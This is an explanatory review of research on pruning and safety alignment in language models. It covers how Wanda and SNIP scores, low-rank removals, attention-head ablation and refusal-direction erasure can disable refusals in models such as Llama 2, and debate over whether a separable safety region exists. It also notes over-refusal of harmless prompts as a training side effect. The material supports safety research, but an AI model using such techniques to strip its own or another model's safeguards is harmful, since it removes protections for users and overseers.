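# Pruning and the Brittleness of Safety Alignment in Language Models

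## Safety training, pruning and how their effects are measured

Safety alignment, in its narrow sense, is the stage of training that makes a language model refuse harmful requests. Pruning removes parts of a neural network, usually by setting chosen numbers inside it to zero. Engineers developed it to make networks smaller and cheaper to run. Since about 2024, safety researchers have also used it to remove a small part of a safety-trained model and check whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

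Some researchers hold that refusals depend on a small set of weights, separable from the rest of the model. Others find no such set that stays the same across tests. There is also evidence that safety training concentrates the ability to produce harmful answers in a few weights, and that light pruning makes a model harder to trick. Understanding this dispute requires knowing how a model learns to refuse, how pruning methods choose which weights to remove, and how researchers measure the effects.

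### How a model learns to refuse

During pretraining, developers adjust a language model to predict each next word better across trillions of words of text. The result, called the base model, has learned from everything in that text, including instructions for fraud. A base model can also refuse some unsafe requests. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that the base version of Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, refused about 56% of the unsafe prompts in one test set before any chat training.

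Developers then fine-tune the base model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example is a request with a good answer, and training raises the probability of that answer given that request. If the request is harmful, the good answer is a refusal. Meta described its version in *Llama 2* (2023), the report on a model family that pruning researchers have used heavily. Annotators wrote prompts they thought might draw out unsafe behaviour, then wrote safe replies to them. Meta stopped after a few thousand examples because the model was already writing more detailed safe replies than the average annotator.

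In the next stage, preference training, annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the safer one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use those choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. Its basic training loss is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the loss shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. *Llama 2* shows how two versions of the model replied to a request for a scam email asking for $10,000. The version from before safety RLHF wrote the email, while the later one declined and explained why.

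Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a reward model. For safety, the chosen answer refuses a harmful request and the rejected one complies. Such pairs can be hard to collect. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) took both answers from its own fine-tuned model, and most harmful prompts yielded no pair because the model never complied with them.

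Safety training is a small part of a model's overall training, but it has a large effect on behaviour. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists about 90,000 safety prompts among the 2.27 million in the supervised data for the 7B reasoning version of the model, or 4%. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the released checkpoints of the instruction-following version. Unsafe answers fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning. The rate rose somewhat after DPO and was 3.9% in the final model.

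The Allen Institute's earlier *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that leaving out the safety examples cut an 8B model's safety score from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores barely changed. This shows that the safety data is separable from the other training data. Training on either could still change the same weights, so refusal isn't necessarily confined to its own part of the network.

Safety training can also make a model too cautious. As Meta added safety data, its model more often refused harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called "Christmas Crack".

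The effects of safety training are not permanent, because a trained model is a file of numbers that anyone who has the file can change. A company that serves a model over the internet can watch for misuse, patch the model or close an account. It gives up those options when it releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that determined attackers could fine-tune the released models to bypass refusals, and that OpenAI could neither add protections afterwards nor revoke access. The safety checklist in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) has an entry for the fact that no technical mechanism exists to enforce limits on use.

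### The parts of a network

The numbers in the file are the weights, and most of them are in matrices. A matrix W turns a list of inputs into a list of outputs. The weight W_ij sets how strongly input j affects output i, so row i holds all the weights used to compute output i. The larger gpt-oss model has about 117 billion weights.

A transformer, the design behind current language models, stacks these matrices in layers, 36 of them in the larger gpt-oss model. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. The attention part consists of parallel heads, 64 per layer in gpt-oss, each with its own slice of the attention matrices. Each Llama 2 layer has four attention matrices and three feed-forward matrices.

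A neuron is one hidden unit of the feed-forward part. It has thousands of weights, which form a row in each matrix that feeds it and a column in the matrix that carries its value onward. However, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the study that started much of the debate, uses "neuron" for a single weight.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its outputs can vary. If the second row of a 2×2 matrix is twice the first, the second output is always double the first, so the matrix has rank 1. Any matrix of rank r is a sum of r rank-1 pieces, each a column multiplied by a row. Wei and colleagues loosely call these pieces "ranks" and remove some of them by subtracting them from the matrix. Removing a piece usually changes every weight in the matrix slightly, whereas pruning sets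 a few weights to zero.

### Two reasons to prune

The older reason for pruning a network is to reduce the memory and computation it uses. Work on pruning goes back to at least 1989 and is based on the observation that trained networks have more weights than they need. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) set half the weights in the matrices of Llama 2 70B to zero without retraining. Average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 67.08% to 67.03%. The 7B model had fewer unneeded weights, and its average accuracy fell from 59.7% to 56.2%.

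Pruning can be unstructured, semi-structured or structured, depending on its purpose. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in the network. It is the most precise kind, but *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) points out that it needs special software, gives no reliable speed-up and saves no memory. Structured pruning deletes whole neurons, heads or layers, leaving a smaller network that runs faster on ordinary hardware. Removing a head or neuron also removes the matching weights in the preceding matrices (*Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, 2026). Semi-structured pruning is a compromise that keeps at most a fixed number of weights in every short run, such as two in every four, a pattern that some graphics chips can exploit. For all three kinds, sparsity means the share of weights that pruning has set to zero.

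The other reason to prune is to learn what part of a network does by removing it. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) used pruning to isolate the small circuit behind a chosen feature in image-recognition networks. Wei and colleagues applied this approach to refusals, and say explicitly that they used compression methods to find critical regions. Speed doesn't matter for this purpose, so unstructured pruning works well even though it is awkward for engineers.

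### Two importance scores

Removing weights one at a time and testing the model after each removal would take billions of tests, so researchers instead estimate how much would change without each weight. They run the model on example texts, called calibration data, and compute this estimate, called an importance score, for every weight. Two importance scores are common in this literature.

Sun and colleagues call theirs Wanda, for "weights and activations":

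Wanda score of W_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

Here X_j is the list of values that input j takes over the calibration data, and ‖X_j‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared values. Setting W_ij to zero removes exactly W_ij · X_j from output i, and the score is the size of the removed term. The older method prunes the smallest weights regardless of their inputs. In large language models, a few inputs are about 100 times larger than the rest, so a small weight on one of them can matter more than a large weight elsewhere.

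The second score is SNIP, from Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*. They devised it to prune networks *before* training, though safety researchers apply it afterwards. Its target is the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Imagine a switch c on each weight, with 1 for present and 0 for removed. What one would like to know is how the loss changes when c goes from 1 to 0. Measuring that directly takes a separate run for every weight, so Lee and colleagues measure the slope of the loss at c = 1, which a single forward and backward pass supplies for all weights at once. By the chain rule the slope equals the weight times its gradient, the gradient being the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes:

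SNIP score of W_ij = |W_ij · ∂L/∂W_ij|

This is a first-order estimate. It extends a straight line from the weight's current value to zero, so it is inaccurate to the extent that the true curve bends between those two points.

An example with invented numbers shows how the scores can diverge. Let the first row of W be (0.4, 1.5) and the second (1.0, −3.0). The calibration data is one text of two tokens (words or pieces of words). Input 1 is 3 on the first token and 4 on the second, so its length is √(9 + 16) = 5. Input 2 is 0.8 and −0.6, so its length is 1.

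SNIP also uses the rate at which the loss changes as each output increases. Suppose this rate is +0.4 on the first token and −0.2 on the second for output 1, and +0.1 on both tokens for output 2. The gradient of a weight is its output's rate times its input, summed over the tokens. For W₁₁ that gives 0.4 × 3 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.4.

| Weight | Value | Wanda score | Gradient | SNIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
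| W₁₁ | 0.4 | 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| W₁₂ | 1.5 | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| W₂₁ | 1.0 | 1.0 × 5 = 5.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| W₂₂ | −3.0 | 3.0 × 1 = 3.0 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Each method then removes the weight it scores as less important in each row. Pruning by size alone removes 0.4 and 1.0, Wanda removes 1.5 and −3.0, and SNIP removes 0.4 and −3.0. Wei and colleagues compare weights within a row because Sun and colleagues found that this works better for language models than comparing across a whole layer.

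The two scores rank the weights in the first row differently. W₁₁ multiplies the large input, so removing it changes output 1 the most, which gives it the higher Wanda score. But that change pushes the loss in opposite directions on the two tokens, and the effects mostly cancel, so its SNIP score is low. The rankings differ because Wanda measures damage to the output of one matrix, while SNIP estimates damage to the model's final prediction. Both scores also treat each weight as if it were the only one removed, which is never the case in practice.

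The formulas don't refer to safety, so a weight's score relates to safety only through the calibration data. Sun and colleagues used 128 passages of ordinary web text. Wei and colleagues computed scores on harmful requests paired with refusals, and separately on everyday instructions paired with helpful answers. A weight can score highly on the first set just because it helps the model read the request or write a grammatical reply. Weights are therefore called safety-critical only if removing them reduces refusals much more than it reduces general ability.

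### Counting refusals and harm

Testing that definition requires at least two measurements, one of safety and one of general ability, which is usually called utility. Wei and colleagues measure utility as the average accuracy on six standard benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt. The benchmarks include yes/no questions, grade-school science and common-sense reasoning.

To measure safety, researchers send the model a list of harmful requests. The refusal rate is the share it declines. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share that count as answered, whether the requests are sent plain or inside a jailbreak, an input or intervention meant to make a safety-trained model comply. Studies differ in what they count as answered. Wei and colleagues search each reply for typical refusal phrases and record a success when they find none. *Pruning for Protection* (Hasan, Rugina and Wang,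 2024) uses a fine-tuned language model to sort replies into refused, incomplete and correct, and counts the incomplete ones, which include irrelevant and wrong answers, as successful jailbreaks.

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 60, gives useless replies to 25 and usable ones to 15. Its refusal rate is 60%. Its attack success rate (ASR) is 40% under Hasan and colleagues' rule, and also under Wei and colleagues' rule if the useless replies contain no phrase of refusal. Its rate of harmful generation, meaning usable answers to harmful requests, is only 15%. This difference is important once pruning has damaged a model enough to make its replies incoherent. Some classifiers, such as WildGuard, a language model trained to grade other models' replies, label refusal and harm separately.

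Three lists of requests turn up again and again:

- AdvBench (2023) has 520 short, blunt harmful instructions; Wei and colleagues used 420 to locate weights and kept 100 for testing.
- HEx-PHI (2023) sorts its harmful instructions by categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit.
- HarmBench (2024) combines a broader set of harmful requests with a standard way of running automated attacks and judging the replies.

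### What a small removal might mean

Wei and colleagues suggest at the start of their paper that a small number of safety-critical weights might explain why safety training is so brittle and why cheap fine-tuning so easily undoes it. On this reading, if removing a few weights eliminates a behaviour, the training that produced it was shallow, adding that behaviour but leaving the rest of the model as it was.

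If removing a few weights stops a model from refusing, that does not necessarily show that refusal is stored in those weights. A large, well-learned mechanism may depend on them, or the removal may have damaged a more general ability that refusals need and the utility benchmarks don't test. One successful removal is not enough to tell these cases apart. It helps to know whether different data and scoring methods identify the same weights, whether other behaviours are just as easy to remove, and whether the model can still do the harmful task once it has stopped refusing.

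The answer may also depend on the training method. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three models to refuse using three different methods and found that the method, and not only the data, changed how the models compute refusal internally. If so, a result from Llama 2 may reflect Meta's 2023 training method as much as safety training in general.

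## The case that refusals depend on a small, separable set of weights

If safety training adds refusals on top of a finished model, some weights should matter a great deal for refusing and very little for anything else. Wei and colleagues looked for such weights in the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2, which they chose because the weights are public and Meta had trained the models extensively for safety. They concluded that about 3% of the weights fit this description, and that removing them disables refusals but leaves most other abilities in place. Researchers studying neurons, attention heads and activations have since reached similar conclusions.

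### Why the highest-scoring weights are the wrong target

Wei and colleagues tried the simplest way to find these weights, using Wanda and SNIP to compute importance scores on harmful requests paired with refusals and then removing the highest-scoring weights. The 7B model stopped refusing, but its mean accuracy on the six utility benchmarks fell from 0.58 to about 0.35, which is close to chance. Removing ranks gave the same result, with accuracy falling to 0.38 after the removal of only the top safety rank out of 4,096.

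Refusing a harmful request takes more than recognising harm. Wei and colleagues give the example of a request for five key steps to commit fraud. To decline it properly, a model has to understand that the user wants a list of steps, recognise that fraud is illegal, and write a refusal. Only the second of these abilities is specific to safety. A model that has lost the weights behind the other two can't write much of anything, including a refusal, and its gibberish then counts as a successful attack.

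Wei and colleagues removed anything related to safety from everyday instruction data, then looked for weights that scored high in importance for refusals and low for those instructions.

### Subtracting utility from safety

For single weights they use a set difference. Within each row of a matrix they make two lists. S^s(q) holds the top q% of weights by score on the refusal data, and S^u(p) holds the top p% by score on the everyday data. The safety-critical weights are those on the first list that are not on the second:

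S(p, q) = S^s(q) − S^u(p)

Take a row of ten weights with invented scores, and let both lists hold the top 40%, which is four weights each.

| Weight | Safety score | Utility score | On the safety list | On the utility list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 9.1 | 8.8 | yes | yes |
| w₂ | 8.4 | 1.2 | yes | no |
| w₃ | 7.0 | 7.9 | yes | yes |
| w₄ | 6.2 | 0.8 | yes | no |
| w₅ | 3.0 | 9.5 | no | yes |
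| w₆ | 2.5 | 2.0 | no | no |
| w₇ | 2.1 | 6.1 | no | yes |
| w₈ | 1.4 | 1.7 | no | no |
| w₉ | 0.9 | 0.4 | no | no |
| w₁₀ | 0.3 | 3.3 | no | no |

The difference is {w₂, w₄}. w₁ has the highest safety score, but it stays in the model because ordinary answers also need it. A longer safety list includes more of the weights that refusals depend on. A longer utility list protects more of the model's other behavior; if it grew to eight weights, it would include w₂, leaving only w₄ to remove.

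In the real model, the two lists overlap heavily. Wei and colleagues drew lists of equal length for the 7B model, and the number of weights left after subtraction implies that between 37% and 54% of the top safety weights were also top utility weights. Refusals therefore share many of the weights they use with the rest of the model. The method removes these shared weights from the safety list and tests only those that remain, so it can show that some weights serve refusals almost exclusively, but not that refusals depend on those weights alone.

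When Wei and colleagues computed the scores from only the opening judgement of each reply, such as "I am sorry", the trade-off between lost refusals and lost accuracy was very similar. The weights they found may therefore have more to do with starting a refusal than with explaining one.

A set difference doesn't work for ranks, because two rank-1 pieces can overlap partially, whereas a weight is either on a list or not. Here Wei and colleagues use geometry. They run the calibration data through a matrix W, collect its outputs, and find the few directions that carry most of those outputs. A projection Π keeps the part of an output that lies along the chosen directions and discards the rest. With Π^s built from the refusal data and Π^u from the everyday data, the piece they remove from W is

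ΔW = (I − Π^u) Π^s W

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves an output unchanged. The formula works from right to left. W produces an output, Π^s keeps the part along the safety directions, and (I − Π^u) throws away whatever lies along the utility directions. What is left matters for refusals and is orthogonal, meaning at right angles, to what matters for utility.

Suppose a matrix has two outputs, with a single utility direction, (1, 0), and a single safety direction, (0.6, 0.8). For some input the output is (3, 1). Its component along the safety direction is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, which as a vector is (1.56, 2.08). Removing that whole vector would change the first output, which utility relies on, so the projection removes only (0, 2.08). The new output is (3, −1.08), and its safety component is about 0.94. The component doesn't fall to zero because the safety direction partly overlaps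 the utility direction, and the method doesn't remove the shared part.

### What the removals did

Wei and colleagues measured attack success in three settings. In the ordinary setting, the model gets Meta's system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and the usual chat format, and it answers once. The second setting omits the system prompt and adds to the end of the request a string of characters that an automated search had found to weaken refusals. The third omits both the system prompt and the chat format. The model then answers five times with some randomness, and the attack counts as successful if at least one answer is not a refusal.

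| Model | What they removed | ASR, ordinary | ASR, added string | ASR, five samples | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.86% of weights | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| 7B | 2.41% of weights | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| 7B | 6 of 4,096 ranks | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| 13B | 0.93% of weights | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 13B | 1.72% of weights | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
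| 13B | up to 120 of 5,120 ranks | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.61 |

In the ordinary setting, the unpruned 7B model answered none of the 100 test requests. After fewer than 3% of its weights were removed, it failed to refuse about nine in ten, while its mean accuracy stayed above 0.5. Changing fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5%, was also enough to raise attack success sharply. In the most striking case, removing six safety ranks while protecting the top 96 utility ranks barely reduced measured accuracy.

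These results come from a search over many combinations of list lengths and numbers of ranks, and the table shows some of the best. They show that some removals of this size do this much harm, but not that a typical one does. Removing weights at random can also weaken refusals. When Wei and colleagues removed 10% of the weights this way, the 7B model became noticeably less safe, but its accuracy also fell below 0.5. The main evidence that the scores identify weights that matter for safety is the difference between targeted and random removal, along with the finding that pruning the lowest-scoring weights slightly strengthened the 7B model against some attacks.

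The results also vary in ways that the headline figure of 3% doesn't show. When Wei and colleagues removed less than 1% of the weights, the models mostly kept refusing in ordinary use and stopped only under attack. When attack success in ordinary use was about 0.9, accuracy was 0.51 to 0.55 on tests where guessing scores more than a third. Ranks separated safety from utility more cleanly in the 7B model than in the 13B model, where attack success in ordinary use reached 0.91 only when accuracy fell to 0.52.

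Three per cent of seven billion weights is 210 million, which is a small share of the model but far too many for anyone to inspect one by one. Six ranks are small in a different sense, because six rank-1 pieces for each of the 224 matrices in the 7B model take about 15 million numbers to write down. The change they describe is still spread over nearly every weight.

### Where safety and utility overlap

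Wei and colleagues also compared the two lists layer by layer. For each matrix, they took the top 5% of weights for safety and the top 5% for utility and computed the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of weights on both lists divided by the number on at least one. In the ten-weight example, two weights are on both lists and six are on at least one, so the IoU is 0.33. Two randomly drawn lists, each with 5% of the weights, would have an IoU of about 0.03.

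Safety and utility weights overlapped less in the feed-forward matrices than in the attention matrices. A similar measure for ranks, which is 0 when the safety and utility directions are orthogonal and 1 when one set contains the other, showed the same pattern. Wei and colleagues take this to mean that the feed-forward layers hold more specialised knowledge, with safety and general ability more separate there. This would make the feed-forward layers the better place to look for separable weights, though the study measured overlap in importance scores rather than what the layers do.

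They compared their method with probing, a standard way to find where a network represents something. They trained a simple classifier on the output of each attention head to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then pruned the heads whose classifiers did best. At any given level of accuracy for the pruned model, this raised attack success less than pruning the set difference did. The classifiers for more than half of the 1,024 heads in the 7B model had an accuracy above 0.95, and the worst had 0.78. Information about harm is present almost everywhere in the network, so finding it in a head is weak evidence that refusals depend on that head.

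### Safety neurons

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied whole neurons and tried to add safety instead of removing it. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B to follow instructions, then trained each further with DPO on safety data. They scored every neuron by how much its values differed between the two versions. They then ran the less safe version and, at each token, replaced the values of the top-scoring neurons with those from the safer version.

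Replacing 20,000 neurons restored over 90% of the safer version's performance. That is 5.7% of the neurons in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen neurons, spread over the layers in the same way, had no effect. The neurons identified across five training runs with different random seeds overlapped by more than 95%.

The effect carried over to requests from other sources, though less completely. Chen and colleagues used a trained model to score replies, with lower scores for safer replies. On their main test, replacing the neurons lowered Llama 2's score from −2.4 to −12.0, slightly below the safety-trained version's −11.8. On HarmBench, it lowered the score from 5.0 to −8.0, while the safety-trained version scored −11.0.

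This supports the claim that safety depends on a small part of the network, but not the claim that the part is separable. When Chen and colleagues trained models for helpfulness and repeated the search, they found many of the same neurons, about 15,000 in all. Giving those neurons the values they take in the helpful model made the safe model more helpful and less safe, and the reverse exchange made the helpful model safer and less helpful. This suggests that safety and helpfulness use the same neurons in different ways, which is hard to reconcile with a region that serves only refusals. Wei and colleagues' set difference would have excluded many such shared components.

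Chen and colleagues also conclude that the safety neurons are "prevalent in the pre-trained base models" and that safety training makes use of them. As evidence, they show that base models became much safer when given the safety neurons' values from the safety-trained versions. But their training method only scaled the output of existing neurons, without changing the underlying weights. Because it could not create new safety neurons, the finding that they already existed is partly a result of the design. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that training for commercial models usually changes all the weights, and that the effect of such training on safety neurons is unknown.

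### Safety heads

Disabling a much smaller component, a single attention head, can greatly increase how often attacks succeed. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, disabled attention heads one at a time and measured how much the model's response to a harmful request changed. In Llama 2 7B chat, disabling the most important head raised average attack success from 0.04 to 0.64. This changed 0.006% of the parameters, about 400,000 of seven billion. In Vicuna 7B, another chat model built on Llama 2, the rate rose from 0.27 to 0.55.

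Zhou and colleagues tested all 1,024 attention heads in the Llama model. Most made almost no difference, and the few that mattered were largely the same on two lists of harmful requests. Scores on general benchmarks changed little. They also counted nonsensical replies as failed attacks, so broken text doesn't explain the increase in successful attacks.

This seems to contradict Wei and colleagues' weak result from pruning heads, but the two groups chose heads differently. Wei and colleagues picked heads from which a classifier could detect harmfulness, which is possible with nearly every head. Zhou and colleagues picked the few heads whose removal changed the model's behaviour.

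How they disabled a head matters even more. One method makes the head spread its attention evenly over all the preceding text, so it still produces an output but can no longer pick out particular words. The other shrinks the head's output almost to nothing, which is close to pruning the head. When they chose heads for their effect across a whole list of requests, the first method raised attack success by 0.68 and 0.63 on two test lists, averaged over groups of one to five heads, while the second raised it by 0.02 and 0.00. When they chose heads separately for each request, the second method raised it by 0.22 and 0.30, which was still less than the first.

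Zhou and colleagues infer that safety heads work by extracting harmful content from the request, and suggest that redundancy elsewhere in the model can hide a head's importance when its output is removed. It is also possible that a head sending a misleading signal could do more damage than one sending none. Under either explanation, their strongest result is stronger evidence that refusals are easy to disrupt through one head than that refusals are stored there or would disappear if the head were deleted.

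Two further results suggest that these heads come partly from pretraining. Llama 2 chat and Vicuna share a base model but had different fine-tuning, and their lists of important heads overlapped substantially. Zhou and colleagues also put the base model's attention weights back into the chat model and found it nearly as safe as before. Evidently, heads from pretraining could already do what refusals required, so safety training didn't need to change the attention weights much. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025), which used a separate model to grade replies for harm, likewise found that much of a model's safety depends on a small subset of heads.

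### A refusal direction

Another place to look is the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a running list of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many researchers think concepts correspond to directions in that space.

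Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed one such direction for each of 13 chat models, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters in size:

r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

When they erased the part of every activation that lay along r, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added r, the models refused harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B replied that it couldn't list three health benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous. The experiment could therefore both suppress and induce refusals, which removing weights can't do. Damage to a model might stop it from refusing, but is unlikely to make it fluently refuse harmless requests.

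Side effects on most benchmarks were small. Llama 3 70B's score fell from 79.9 to 79.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 91.2 to 90.8 on school mathematics. But accuracy fell consistently on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, dropping from 61.8 to 59.5 in the same model. Arditi and colleagues note that its questions on misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies are close to topics that models refuse.

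Erasing one direction from the activations is mathematically equivalent to making a rank-1 change to each matrix that writes to the residual stream. This is the simplest possible version of the low-rank removals that Wei and colleagues used, and it works in five model families, whereas they tested one.

Llama 2 was unusual among those families. With the direction erased, the 7B model answered 79.9% of HarmBench requests without a system prompt, but only 22.6% with Meta's default prompt. For the 70B model, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Qwen 7B showed no such gap, at 74.8% and 79.2%. Wei and colleagues found that removing under 1% of the weights leaves ordinary refusals in place but sharply reduces refusals under attack. Only their ordinary test included the system prompt, so some of that difference may come from the prompt's absence rather than the attacks.

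Arditi and colleagues also connect the refusal direction to attention heads. In a small Qwen model, the eight heads that contribute most to the direction normally attend to the user's instruction. When they added an adversarial string to the end of the request, these heads attended to the string instead, and the refusal direction almost vanished from the activations. They examined only one model and one string, but the result agrees with Zhou and colleagues' view that certain heads pass on evidence of harm.

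They describe their work as closer to an existence proof than a careful study of how to find the best direction. They also say the direction's meaning is unclear, since it could stand for "harm" or "danger" as easily as for refusal. Later research has addressed both points.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, trained directions to control refusal instead of computing them from averages. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction affects refusals. A cone here is the set of all non-negative combinations of a few orthogonal directions. They also found several directions that were independent in a stricter sense, meaning that erasing one doesn't change how strongly another appears in any layer. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing more of these together removed more refusals. A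 single direction is therefore too simple a description of refusal, but five dimensions out of several thousand is still very few, so the results remain consistent with the claim that refusals have a compact basis. They undermine the idea that this basis is unique, because different directions can each have a large effect on refusals.

Models also refuse for reasons other than safety, for instance because a question is incomplete or asks for something they can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 types of refusal. The directions differed clearly, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means orthogonal. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect. The model refused more of everything, harmful or not, and the choice of direction mainly changed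 the style of the refusal. Erasing the safety direction was more selective. Refusals on safety grounds collapsed, but the model still turned down roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete, ambiguous or impossible requests. These results suggest that refusals share a general control but also have components specific to particular reasons. They give some support for separability, since safety refusals can disappear while others partly remain.

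*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* distinguishes a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of harmfulness. *HARC* (2026) also finds two separable directions, and fine-tunes models to tie them together as a defence.

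Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, used the public training checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B to trace when the refusal direction forms. The directions that represent moral content were nearly complete by the end of pretraining, with a cosine similarity of 0.999 to their final pretrained form. Supervised fine-tuning rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later training left them unchanged. The base model had only a weak forerunner of the refusal direction, which had a similarity of 0.155 to the later direction and did not move closer to it during the last part of pretraining. Erasing the refusal direction cut refusals on the test requests from 25% to zero and barely lowered the moral judgement score, from 0.75 to 0.73. Because the model refused only 25% of requests to begin with, this is a less demanding test than those on models that refuse nearly everything.

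This finding can be reconciled with the work of Chen and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues, who trace safety components back to pretraining. Both can be true if pretraining teaches a model to recognise harm and later training builds most of the link from recognising harm to refusing. A model could then lose the link and still recognise harm, which would explain how a small change can switch refusals off while leaving the model's understanding intact. The link may differ between models. Reblitz-Richardson found that refusals in Llama 3.1 draw on moral content more broadly than those in Olmo 3, and that the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, can lead it into or out of a refusal.

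### Sparsity as a measure of brittleness

Attack papers from 2025 and 2026, including *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026), report far smaller sets in newer models such as Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. Sparse safety is now a premise of defensive research as well. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), which proposes a way to spread safety over more of the network, summarizes earlier work as showing that pruning 1–5% of neurons can badly weaken safety with little effect on general ability. That summary mixes units, because the "neurons" in Wei and colleagues' work are single weights. There is not yet a common scale for comparing percentages of weights, percentages of neurons and numbers of ranks.

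The lack of a common scale matters because Wei and colleagues propose the size of the safety-critical set as a measure of brittleness. Developers normally judge safety by red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave, and the results depend on how inventive the attackers are. A count of safety-critical weights would come from the model itself and could complement those tests. Freezing these weights did little to protect refusals from later fine-tuning, but Wei and colleagues also suggest making them harder to isolate.

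In Wei and colleagues' data, which model looks more brittle depends on whether weights or ranks are removed. When weights are removed, the 13B model looks more brittle than the 7B model. Removing 1.46% of its weights raised ordinary attack success to 0.86, while removing 2.03% of the 7B model's weights raised it to only 0.81. When ranks are removed, the order is reversed, because the 13B model kept most of its ordinary refusals in the removals that best preserved accuracy, and the 7B model did not. A usable measure would need a single unit and evidence that it predicts how models hold up against real attacks. Wei and colleagues tested only the Llama 2 chat family because they lacked other strongly aligned models with public weights, and they caution that models trained on different data or by different methods might behave differently.

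## The case that there is no single safety region in the weights

Wei and colleagues showed that removing a few per cent of a model's weights can stop it from refusing, but they didn't check whether different data would have led them to the same weights. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) checked this for Wei's method and three others in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* They reason that a safety region, if it exists, is a property of the model, so any reasonable collection of harmful requests should lead to it. The regions they found changed with the data, and they conclude that current methods can't identify a stable one. Studies of fine-tuning and of vision-language models have also raised doubts.

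### Searching again with different data

Li and colleagues set three conditions for a safety region. Changing the region must affect how the model handles harmful requests but not its other abilities. Different safety data must also identify the same region, a condition they call convergent identifiability. Earlier studies had tested the first two conditions to some extent, but not the third.

The methods they tested work on parts of different sizes:

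- SNIP and Wanda, as Wei and colleagues used them, select single weights.
- SafeNeuron, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, selects rows or columns of a matrix that rank as important for every harmful request in the data. (A 2026 defence with the same name is unrelated.)
- NLSR works on the weights of LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes the model, trains two thin matrices for each original one, and adds their product to it.
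- SafeLayer looks for a run of consecutive layers.

For every method except SafeLayer, they used ten datasets: the one from the original study and nine samples of the same size from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of harmful questions and answers. The SNIP and Wanda datasets each had 128 harmful requests paired with short refusals. In the IoU of ten sets, a weight counts as shared only if all ten contain it. They then removed from these sets the weights that scored highly on everyday instructions, as Wei and colleagues had done, and measured the overlap again. The ranges below cover several models and list lengths.

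| Method | What it selects | IoU of ten sets | IoU after removing utility weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | rows and columns | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | LoRA weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

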